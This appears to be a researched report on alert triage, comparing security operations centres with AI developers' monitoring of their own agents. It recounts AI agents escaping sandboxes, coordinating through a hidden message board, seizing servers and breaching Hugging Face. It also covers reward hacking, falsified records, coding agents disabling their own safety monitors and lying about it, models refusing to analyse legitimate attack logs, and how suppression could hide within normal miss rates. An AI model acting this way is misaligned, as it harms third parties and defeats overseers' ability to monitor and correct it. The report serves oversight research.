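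A staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the pipeline. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has patched some of them. The monitors check much of Anthropic's internal agent use but not all of it, and an incident outside their coverage raises no flag to triage.

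### Flagged training tasks and automatic blocking

Anthropic also triages flags about the tasks it uses to train its models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks in environments and receives a reward for each success. If an environment is flawed, the model may learn to get the reward by cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and people decide whether each flag is correct.

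Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this review was falling behind by spring 2026. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

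When a developer wrongly dismisses an alert about its own model, the mistake can affect how the next model behaves. To study the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experiment concentrated flaws that would normally be a small part of training, so it doesn't measure how much harm a few wrong dismissals would do.

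Anthropic has added a classifier to its high-risk evaluations that acts before anyone reviews the flag. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false positive interrupts a run, which staff can repeat. Few SOCs could apply the same rule to every alert, because mistakenly shutting down a customer's server is much more expensive.

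### Searching 481 million transcripts afterwards

Developers can also triage old records when a new question arises. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought its models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

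That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

The wider search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken about 770 people a full year, and the runs behind the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

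The four known incidents served as a crude test of the search's recall, but they were few and very similar. All came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The search did not cover harmful acts that involved no internet access.

Outsiders can calculate only part of the narrowing in these systems.

| System | Records checked | Flagged | What reached people |
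|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor, over five months | Tens of millions | About 1,000 at moderate severity | The moderate alerts |
| Anthropic's pipeline in February, per week | Unpublished | About 10,000 | Summaries and about 20 transcripts |
| Anthropic's pipeline in August, per week | No figure in the commentaries | No figure in the commentaries | About 50 trajectories |
| Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million | 9.2 million | No figure; seven runs confirmed as incidents |

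The seven runs make up four incidents, because one model attacked the same company in four of the runs. If each run left one transcript, about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts recorded a break-in. That is roughly 100 times rarer than successful attacks were among alerts at NCSA, where they accounted for about one alert in 13,000.

Searching transcripts afterwards is thorough but slow. Anthropic still had the January transcripts and could search them for something new, but seven months had passed and the break-in had already happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies have a legal duty to report an AI incident only once they know about it, and that this search shows how expensive it is to find out. Anthropic says its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, so the four incidents look like failures of detection,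 and nothing in its account suggests that someone had closed an alert about them.

### Where the comparison with a SOC breaks down

SOCs have far more confirmed incidents to learn from than AI developers do. Microsoft could train its classifier on incidents that thousands of customers had graded. OpenAI's monitor has had no real top-level case, and Anthropic reported in February that neither its supervisor nor its employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to the catastrophes it worries about. With so few real examples, developers have to test on invented ones, and they cannot tell from an empty top category whether there were no such cases or the monitor missed them.

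The shortage also affects what happens after escalation. Anthropic says it is more likely to assign a full team to a major problem that staff have already observed, and less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. But the first sign of a serious problem might well look rare and inconclusive. Anthropic has not tested how well its investigations work, and expects them to catch blatant misalignment but not always subtler forms.

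A SOC may also learn of a missed attack from the victim. Anthropic relied partly on this in February, when it argued that affected users would probably report many of the most serious incidents its monitors missed. At the time, it did not know about the January break-in. This is only a partial counterexample, because the argument was about customers' use of Claude and the break-in happened during a test.

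People who read the same transcript may disagree about whether it shows an incident at all. By contrast, whether an intruder got into a server is a question of fact, though the evidence may be missing. The August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that outsiders may be unable to observe. Under this definition, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. Fully understanding it might require tools that don't yet exist, so a reviewer with only a transcript cannot apply the definition directly.

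Anthropic has already reversed one such judgement. In July, it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, after more analysis of the same runs, it concluded that the incidents showed misalignment, because the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless about possible harm. In SOC terms, Anthropic reclassified three alerts from something like benign triggers to true positives.

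OpenAI has published a case in which an automated process asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model began to reply with hostile commands, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. Some readers thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. A triage system could learn to close such cases if it is trained on OpenAI's interpretation, or to escalate them if it is trained on the readers' interpretation.

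Unlike a SOC, developers can rerun the model under suspicion. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the recorded incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public code library, kept taking offensive actions until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

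The monitor can also read the agent's stated reasons, which network logs rarely contain. These help it recognise a plan, but the agent's excuses can also mislead it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that read the agent's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the agent's repeated claim that nothing was real led them to conclude that no harm was taking place. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and the new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this type of behaviour.

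In February, Anthropic's supervisor, filter and summariser were all Claude models, as were the agents they monitored. Anthropic trusts its automated evaluators mainly because people have spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, but also because Claude Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in use. The company judged that behaviour partly from user reports and partly from its own monitoring, so some of the evidence for trusting the model comes from monitoring that the model itself does.

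## Incidents in which alerts fired and were set aside

In several serious security incidents, a detector raised a correct alert in time to limit the damage, but the people who examined it decided it needed no urgent action. This happened at the retailer Target in 2013, at the phone-software company 3CX in 2023, and at OpenAI in June 2026, two weeks before the company's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

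### Target and 3CX

In late 2013, attackers put malware on Target's checkout terminals and stole about 40 million payment card numbers. Target's malware-detection software raised alerts during the attack. The company later said its security team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. Target learned of the theft in mid-December from the US Justice Department.

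Staff at 3CX, which makes a phone app for businesses and claimed 12 million daily users, mistook correct alerts for false positives. In March 2023, attackers tampered with the app so that its installer also delivered malware, according to *3CX Active Intrusion Campaign* (WA SOC, 2023), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations centre. The security company SentinelOne saw a spike in alerts about the app from 22 March (IT Supply Chain, *SmoothOperator*, 2023). That day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was getting the alerts. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) reports that 3CX's support team knew of the alerts but did nothing for a week.

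3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that his company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) repeats his account to The Register, a technology news site. His team had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs. VirusTotal found nothing, so the team judged SentinelOne's alert a false positive. Galea said false positives were not unusual for internet phone apps. The team checked again a few days later and got the same result.

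The check was reasonable but weaker than it looked. SentinelOne had reacted to the app's behaviour, whereas a scan of the file mainly helps when antivirus companies already know the malware. Repeating the scan added little, because the scanners were likely to miss the malware again for the same reason. Past false alarms about phone apps also made another one seem likely, and a triage model trained on that history might well have labelled this alert a false alarm too.

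The mistake also mattered to 3CX's customers, because the alerts fired on their machines and those who trusted the maker of the app had a reason to close them. Galea said 3CX realised the extent of the breach only when CrowdStrike, another security company, supplied the details. Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* (2023) quotes a 30 March notice in which 3CX traced the problem to a software library bundled with the app.

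### What OpenAI's staff noticed in late May

The Hugging Face incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat.

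The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. During training runs in May, other agents had begun leaving messages for each other there, and by 26 May some had used the server to get onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both disallowed internet access and an agent using the server as a message board.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats this as the first of several missed warnings, but it was an observation by staff, and OpenAI mentions no automatic alert. The company does not say what the team concluded or whom the team told. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know the message board existed.

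Missing a warning during training can delay the response and also let the model learn the behavior behind the warning. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was trained while agents had the message board and the unintended internet access. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and that this probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board during the later test. If someone had investigated in May, OpenAI might have both closed the route to the internet and changed what the model learned.

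### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many machines to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision.

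OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The alert may have looked like a benign trigger because the sweep came from a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to probe for weaknesses. But these agents were meant to attack an assigned target in isolation, so the communication and movement through the network that the responders had found were not a legitimate part of the test.

The responders also missed that agents had obtained administrator access to the package server and created their own accounts on 26 June, the day before the alert. On 29 June, two days after the decision to let the test continue, the agents first ran their own commands on the server. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July. Stopping the test on 27 June and inspecting the server would probably have revealed the new accounts eight days earlier.

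The warning was suppressed, though apparently not intentionally. The responders understood much of what the detector had found, but the leaders who later had to decide whether testing was safe did not learn about the message board.

### The partial repair of 5 July

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. This time, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised scripts and other signs that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took the server offline that day.

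Over the next day, OpenAI removed the login that the agents had shared, blocked the weakness they had used to become administrators, and rebuilt the server. On 6 July, it reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Staff acted on this alert but addressed only part of the problem. They worked out how the agents had taken over the server and closed that route. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered, so they had little reason to ask whether agents would coordinate again. Rebuilding the server also happened to wipe the board.

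The repair seemed to work at first, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

Two groups at OpenAI had already seen the old board, one in May and one on 27 June. Together with the takeover of the server, their findings would have suggested that agents kept looking for ways out of their sandboxes and sharing what they found. Grouping alerts is supposed to reveal such patterns, but it can only link what reaches the same system. One team's notes, a network alert and a server outage may easily end up in three different places.

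### The breach and the alert of 19 July

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no alert of its own from those days. Its monitors for misaligned reasoning did not yet cover these evaluations. OpenAI therefore missed the breach because of a gap in detection, after earlier failures of triage.

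Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data.

A separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems triggered the alert that led to the discovery. The alert concerned unusual requests from accounts associated with the package server and had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

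| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a test task |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |

Staff took this alert seriously, but they did not begin stopping the runs until five and a half hours later. The agents made their most serious gains of the day during the investigation. When agents work this quickly, waiting for a full explanation before pausing them can do nearly as much harm as closing the alert.

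The day of the week may have contributed to the delay. 19 July and 5 July were Sundays, and 27 June was a Saturday. OpenAI does not mention whether weekend staffing affected any of its responses.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers by following up an alert about something else and comparing findings with Hugging Face.

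### How much earlier OpenAI could have acted

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly in tone. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should" instead of "could" in its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

US Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, goes further and argues that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue anyway, according to his letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). That fairly describes what the on-call staff did on 27 June. It fits the July decision less well, because the leaders who allowed testing to restart knew about the server takeover but not the message board.

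OpenAI's spokesperson answered the senators' questions by pointing to the company's investigation and detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The published reply does not directly address Hawley's charge. METR's outside review cannot settle the charge either, because it examined the agents' behaviour and did not cover OpenAI's detection and response.

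Based on its own retrospective test, OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall on this type of behaviour. A monitor tuned on a known incident should do well on that incident, so the result is poor evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one.

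Even if the claim is right, the extra day's notice from a page would have helped only if the people on call had decided to act on it. Staff had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and decided to let the test run. OpenAI therefore now also expects the people on call to pause the activity when they cannot quickly rule out a severe problem.

### Whether the agents altered any alert

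On 19 July, agents read credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert about their activity two hours and 40 minutes earlier. Access to a monitoring tool could in principle let an intruder interfere with it. OpenAI does not report that anyone used the credentials this way or that any alert was altered or deleted, but it does not discuss the question directly.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small passages of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. In the reasoning METR saw, the agents were always trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people.

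OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use different records from the transcripts METR received. Which records they use matters because a monitor, or a later triage model, can only assess the records it receives. In this case the agents also discussed the deception openly in their reasoning, which would have given a monitor another way to detect it.

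### Whether an AI system has hidden a real alert

The published accounts of these incidents contain no confirmed case of an AI triage model hiding a real alert. People made the decisions at Target, 3CX and OpenAI. Their mistakes show that triage can lead to a correct alert being ignored, but they are not evidence that an AI model would deliberately hide one.

Refusals by AI models hindered the investigation at Hugging Face. The company asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse its attack logs, and both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run without those restrictions. A refusal delays investigators, but they can see it and try something else, which they would have no reason to do if a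 model wrongly reported that the logs were harmless.

The closest confirmed case involved coding agents at OpenAI in October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two episodes that the company disclosed that month. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates them to 3 and 6 October.

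In the 3 October episode, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from feedback in Slack, a workplace chat app, and told it not to post any messages there. When the safety monitor in its workflow stalled, the agent at first concluded that the rule did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its conclusion and had the alerts switched off. The monitor kept recording findings, but no person received them. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

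This looks like suppression, but neither news account mentions that any of the unseen findings concerned a real incident. The agent also had an ordinary coding job and had not been asked to decide which alerts mattered.

On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while copying code from another project. It also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required there to be none. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. Because the agent had disabled detection, there may have been no alerts to suppress.

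OpenAI has not settled on an explanation. The agents may have followed their instructions too literally or misunderstood why monitoring was important. The Sol agent was explicitly told not to send messages. The Astra agent was told never to disable the monitor, but it passed on a looser requirement when it delegated the work, and both agents then read this as permission.

The other possibility is that the models tend to avoid monitoring in particular. The Sol agent considered the harmless reading of its instructions before rejecting it, and a misunderstanding of the task does not easily explain the Astra agent's false denial. Neither point is conclusive, because agents can contradict themselves and misreport their work for ordinary reasons. OpenAI plans to compare how the models behave in matched situations and to rerun them from the same point.

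Neither episode received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which an agent launched software with monitoring turned off for that software but not for the agent itself.

The lack of a confirmed case involving a triage model is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because wrongly closed alerts are hard to notice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let a six-person team from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. The team will examine part of this question by assessing whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

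## How often AI triage closes real attacks without any tampering

Even without tampering, AI triage systems close alerts about real attacks. In the most detailed measurement, from October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues gave the same 1,247 alerts to five common designs built on one language model. The best of the five closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts. A sixth design, which they built after studying the mistakes, closed seven.

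### The ALERT-BENCH test

The ALERT-BENCH test replays recorded enterprise logs through a working SIEM. The logs cover four days in which an attacker searched a web server for hidden directories, looked for weaknesses in WordPress (software for running websites), scanned for other services, and gained higher privileges on a machine. The SIEM's rules trigger alerts for both the attack and ordinary activity. Annotations that the AI system cannot see show which alerts belong to the attack.

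ALERT-BENCH gives the system a single alert. The system can look up related alerts by rule, machine and time, follow a user name or address through the records, count alerts, and search for unusual patterns. It has to decide what to look for, as a tier-1 analyst does, whereas some earlier tests supplied the relevant evidence with the alert. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert and justify the decision.

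All five designs used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision, then revises it | 115 | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54.2% |
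| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its decision | 158 | 70.2% |

The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from the study's F1 scores and its total of 602 missed attack alerts across the five designs.

Using more computation did not help. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens per alert as Direct-Prompt and wrongly closed 67 more attack alerts. The designs also made different mistakes, and only 26 attack alerts got past all five. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would cut the miss rate to 11.6%, but it would also send 143 harmless alerts to analysts and investigate every alert five times.

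### How the agents came to close real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and found that the agents often treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. ReAct closed 30.3% of the attack alerts when its searches returned at least one record and 98.6% when they returned nothing. An empty result means only that the query matched no records, perhaps because the agent searched the wrong period or used too narrow a term.

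Empty searches were weak evidence that an alert was harmless. The five designs together closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed after empty searches was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Closing alerts this way still looked successful most of the time, because the other 937 closures were correct.

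Longer searching could make triage worse. ReAct missed more attacks than Direct-Prompt despite having more searches available, and it ended up with no records much more often, which helps explain the difference. When both found records, they made similar decisions, escalating 79 and 85 of the same 120 attack alerts, respectively. Some attacks may have left less to find, so the empty results may not have caused all of the closures that followed them. The other 391 misses came after at least one search had returned something, so empty results cannot explain them.

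Asking a model to check its own work made it less accurate. With Self-Refine, the model changed its decision on 95 alerts, correcting 16 wrong answers and making 79 right ones wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine changes, the model had retrieved no new records and reached a different conclusion after rereading the same evidence in the same conversation.

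Self-Refine's review mostly created needless work, raising the number of harmless alerts it escalated from 8 to 65 while losing only six attack alerts overall. Chain-of-Verification's review, which was meant to catch errors, reduced the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67, raising its miss rate from 46% to 70%.

The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating, while Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 before closing and 2.55 before escalating. Part of this gap is expected, because finding signs of an attack is a reason to escalate. But none of the five designs required a more complete investigation before closing.

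### AIDA's four agents

As a remedy, Tsegai and colleagues propose AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the investigation among four agents. The agents share a ledger that they can add to but not overwrite.

The Strategist reads the alert and decides what evidence to look for. It can request up to five searches in a round, and must then commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it. The Executor, ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches. It records whether each search found something, found nothing, or failed to run, so the other agents cannot mistake a technical failure for an absence of evidence.

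The Adversary then reviews the verdict using the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, which makes it less likely to repeat the same mistake. It can point to evidence that contradicts the verdict or name missing evidence that might change it. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge, then either decides or orders another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds. This arrangement corrected the mistaken verdict on the mail-server login described in the opening section.

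AIDA closed seven of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the sample, and only 12 of those were harmless. It ran an average of 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, compared with 1.6 cents for the cheapest of the other designs. AIDA would cost about $1,500 a day to process the roughly 13,800 daily alerts that NCSA had left after automatic handling.

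The debate between the agents probably did not cause the drop in misses. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation, so it never prevented a missed attack. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, 54 of which were attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of the attack alerts, the same number as the full system. The full system reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens.

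Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the Strategist and its instructions. The instructions say that wrongly closing an alert is the more serious error, that the Strategist should try other searches when one finds nothing, and that a scan may leave no trace except the alert. That advice suits this test unusually well, because nearly all its attack alerts came from scans and similar probing. The researchers had also adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

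### How far these results apply elsewhere

AIDA did much worse on attack alerts that did not involve probing a web server, closing four of the five. It closed all three alerts about scanning for other services and one of the two about privilege escalation (an intruder gaining higher privileges), which is usually more urgent than a scan. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable rate. Three of AIDA's seven misses may have been nearly impossible to avoid from the alert alone, because harmless activity had produced the same log line except for the time and process number.

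Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second set of recorded logs, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks. It missed one of 20 attack alerts. AIDA's Strategist agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so it found only the alert it had started with, and the other agents accepted this incomplete evidence. The five original designs were not tested on these logs, so their miss rates of 40% to 70% come from a single scenario.

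The choice of model matters at least as much as the design. With AIDA's instructions unchanged, Llama 3.1 8B caught five of the 54 attack alerts in the smaller test and GPT-OSS 120B caught 33. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but also escalated 31 harmless alerts. Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough for a SOC to run on its own hardware, matched GPT-4.1's score. GPT-4.1 was 18 months old when the study appeared, and newer models may do better with the simpler designs too.

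A per-alert miss rate can also exaggerate how often a SOC would miss an attack. All 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, and Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of them, so analysts would almost certainly have learned that someone was attacking the web server. *CT0*, whose ranking test used alerts from the same family of datasets, reports that an earlier version of its model kept only 7.8% of the attack records, but that these came from 30 of the 48 attack stages.

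This is less reassuring when an attack triggers few alerts. The insider who mined cryptocurrency on NCSA's computers triggered only one, and in an incident like that, closing the alert means missing the attack.

### Why accuracy misleads when attacks are rare

Direct-Prompt made the right decision on 1,155 of the 1,247 alerts (92.6%), even though it closed two in five attack alerts. Closing every alert would have been 82% accurate. Chain-of-Verification was right on 1,020 alerts, two fewer than if it had closed them all.

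The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × share of harmless alerts closed

When few alerts are real, recall has almost no weight.

The effect can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts, of which 100 are real, a base rate of one in 1,000. If the error rates from ALERT-BENCH stayed the same, the results would be:

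| System | Real alerts closed | Harmless alerts escalated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing every alert | 100 | 0 | 99.90% |
| Direct-Prompt | 40 | 98 | 99.86% |
| AIDA | 3 | 1,173 | 98.82% |

Direct-Prompt escalated only one harmless alert in the test, so the 98 is a rough estimate. Even so, a buyer who chose by accuracy would rank AIDA last and prefer to close every alert. A SOC that could not investigate 1,173 false alarms might reasonably prefer Direct-Prompt, but to decide, it would need to know how many attacks each system missed and how many false alarms it raised.

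Tuning a system for accuracy can also make it close more of the alerts that analysts would escalate. Chen and colleagues tested GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions to improve its score, on alerts about Windows password hashes from a company's SOC. Without tuning, the model agreed with the SOC's analysts on 54.7% of the alerts and escalated 82.7% of those the analysts had escalated. GEPA raised the agreement to 87.3%, but the tuned model escalated only 49.0% of the alerts the analysts had escalated. The analysts had escalated just 19 of the 150 alerts, so a model that closed every alert would also have agreed with them 87.3% of the time.

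The outcome depends on the method and the type of alert. ACE, another method that tunes for accuracy, improved both figures on the password alerts. But on alerts about programs running on the company's machines, recall fell from 77.3% with no tuning to 58.0% with ACE and 49.0% with GEPA. REFINE had the highest recall on these alerts, at 80.7%.

Vendors often advertise accuracy. Rapid7 (2025), which sells security software, claims 99.93% accuracy for its alert triage. Closing every alert would be more accurate in any SOC where fewer than about one alert in 1,400 is real.

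### Stellar Cyber's 99.7% agreement

Stellar Cyber, which sells a security platform, claims that its triage software agreed with human analysts 99.7% of the time over 124 days of customer trials. The announcement, in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, describes the study as independent, though its findings come from the customers' end-of-trial reports.

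The published counts are difficult to reconcile. According to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour*, the software closed 8,047 alerts as confident false positives, which was 64% of its verdicts, and escalated another 1,875. That implies about 12,600 verdicts (8,047 ÷ 0.64), but the trials covered 138,475 alerts. The release on Stellar Cyber's site applies the 64% to all the alerts, which would mean about 88,600 closures, 11 times the number counted. The 12,600 verdicts might cover merged cases, or only the alerts the software was set up to handle. Either way, it is unclear what happened to the other 126,000 or so alerts.

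The difference affects how reassuring the 99.7% is. Suppose analysts independently judged all 12,600 verdicts and disagreed with 0.3% of them, or about 38. If all 38 were real attacks that the software had closed, and all 1,875 escalations were correct, the miss rate would be 38 ÷ 1,913, or 2%. If the 99.7% instead covers all 138,475 alerts, analysts disagreed with about 415, and the same calculation gives a miss rate of 18%.

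Even the lower figure is reliable only if the analysts were right and, as with Elastic's 92% agreement, seeing the software's verdict did not sway them. Stellar Cyber keeps a human review step, and its spokesperson Lisa Liu told Help Net Security that one missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident."

CrowdStrike, another security company, reports more than 98% agreement between its triage AI and its analysts. The company's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* gives more informative figures for the confidence level CrowdStrike uses for automatic triage. On a test set of real alerts from Windows machines, 98% of the software's false-positive verdicts at that level were correct, and the software identified 64.8% of all the false positives.

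For every 10,000 false positives, such a system would correctly close 6,480 and wrongly close about 132 real alerts. The share of real alerts it would miss depends on how many there were. The 98% of closures that are correct should also be compared with the share of all alerts that are false. In a SOC where fewer than 2% of alerts are real, closing every alert would be correct more than 98% of the time.

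### Other tests that count missed attacks

Some newer tests report much lower miss rates than ALERT-BENCH found for its five designs. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents based on 129 patterns from the company's records. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 2.9%, but raised a false alarm on 85 of 319 harmless cases, or 27%. AIDA escalated about 1% of the harmless alerts in its own test. A SOC with 10,000 harmless alerts a day could not use an agent that escalated 27% of them, or 2,700.

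The researchers work for Amazon Web Services, so the company tested its own agent on its own benchmark. Attacks made up 60% of the cases, far more than in a normal queue. Even when the agent reached the correct verdict, it did not always investigate thoroughly. In the attack cases, it found only 42% of the evidence that experts expected it to discover beyond what the alert contained.

Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts under time pressure also miss about 10–15% of real attacks. This estimate comes from operational data, and the analysts did not work on the agent's 794 cases, so it does not show that the agent is better than people.

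*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on two small sets of network alerts. GPT-5 caught 48 of 50 attacks in one set and 4 of 5 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 and 4 of 5. One more miss in the smaller set would have raised either model's miss rate there from 20% to 40%. The task was easier than ALERT-BENCH in one respect, because each alert came with the relevant network traffic and the model didn't have to search for it.

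These results cannot be ranked because the tests differ in how common attacks are, what evidence the system receives, and how readily it escalates. The low figures are still above zero. The 2.9% for the Amazon agent and the 3.1% for AIDA both exceed the 2% that Ndichu and colleagues describe as the usual limit in production systems.

### Telling deliberate suppression from ordinary error

Even an ordinary miss rate of 3% would make a small amount of deliberate suppression hard to notice. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts about real incidents in a year and its triage is as good as AIDA was in the test. It should expect about 31 wrong closures, and if the errors are independent, that number would typically vary by five or six through chance. A model that deliberately closed three more would not stand out. With Direct-Prompt's miss rate, the SOC would expect about 404 wrong closures, with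 typical variation of about 16. The SOC would have to recheck a sample of closed alerts to estimate either total.

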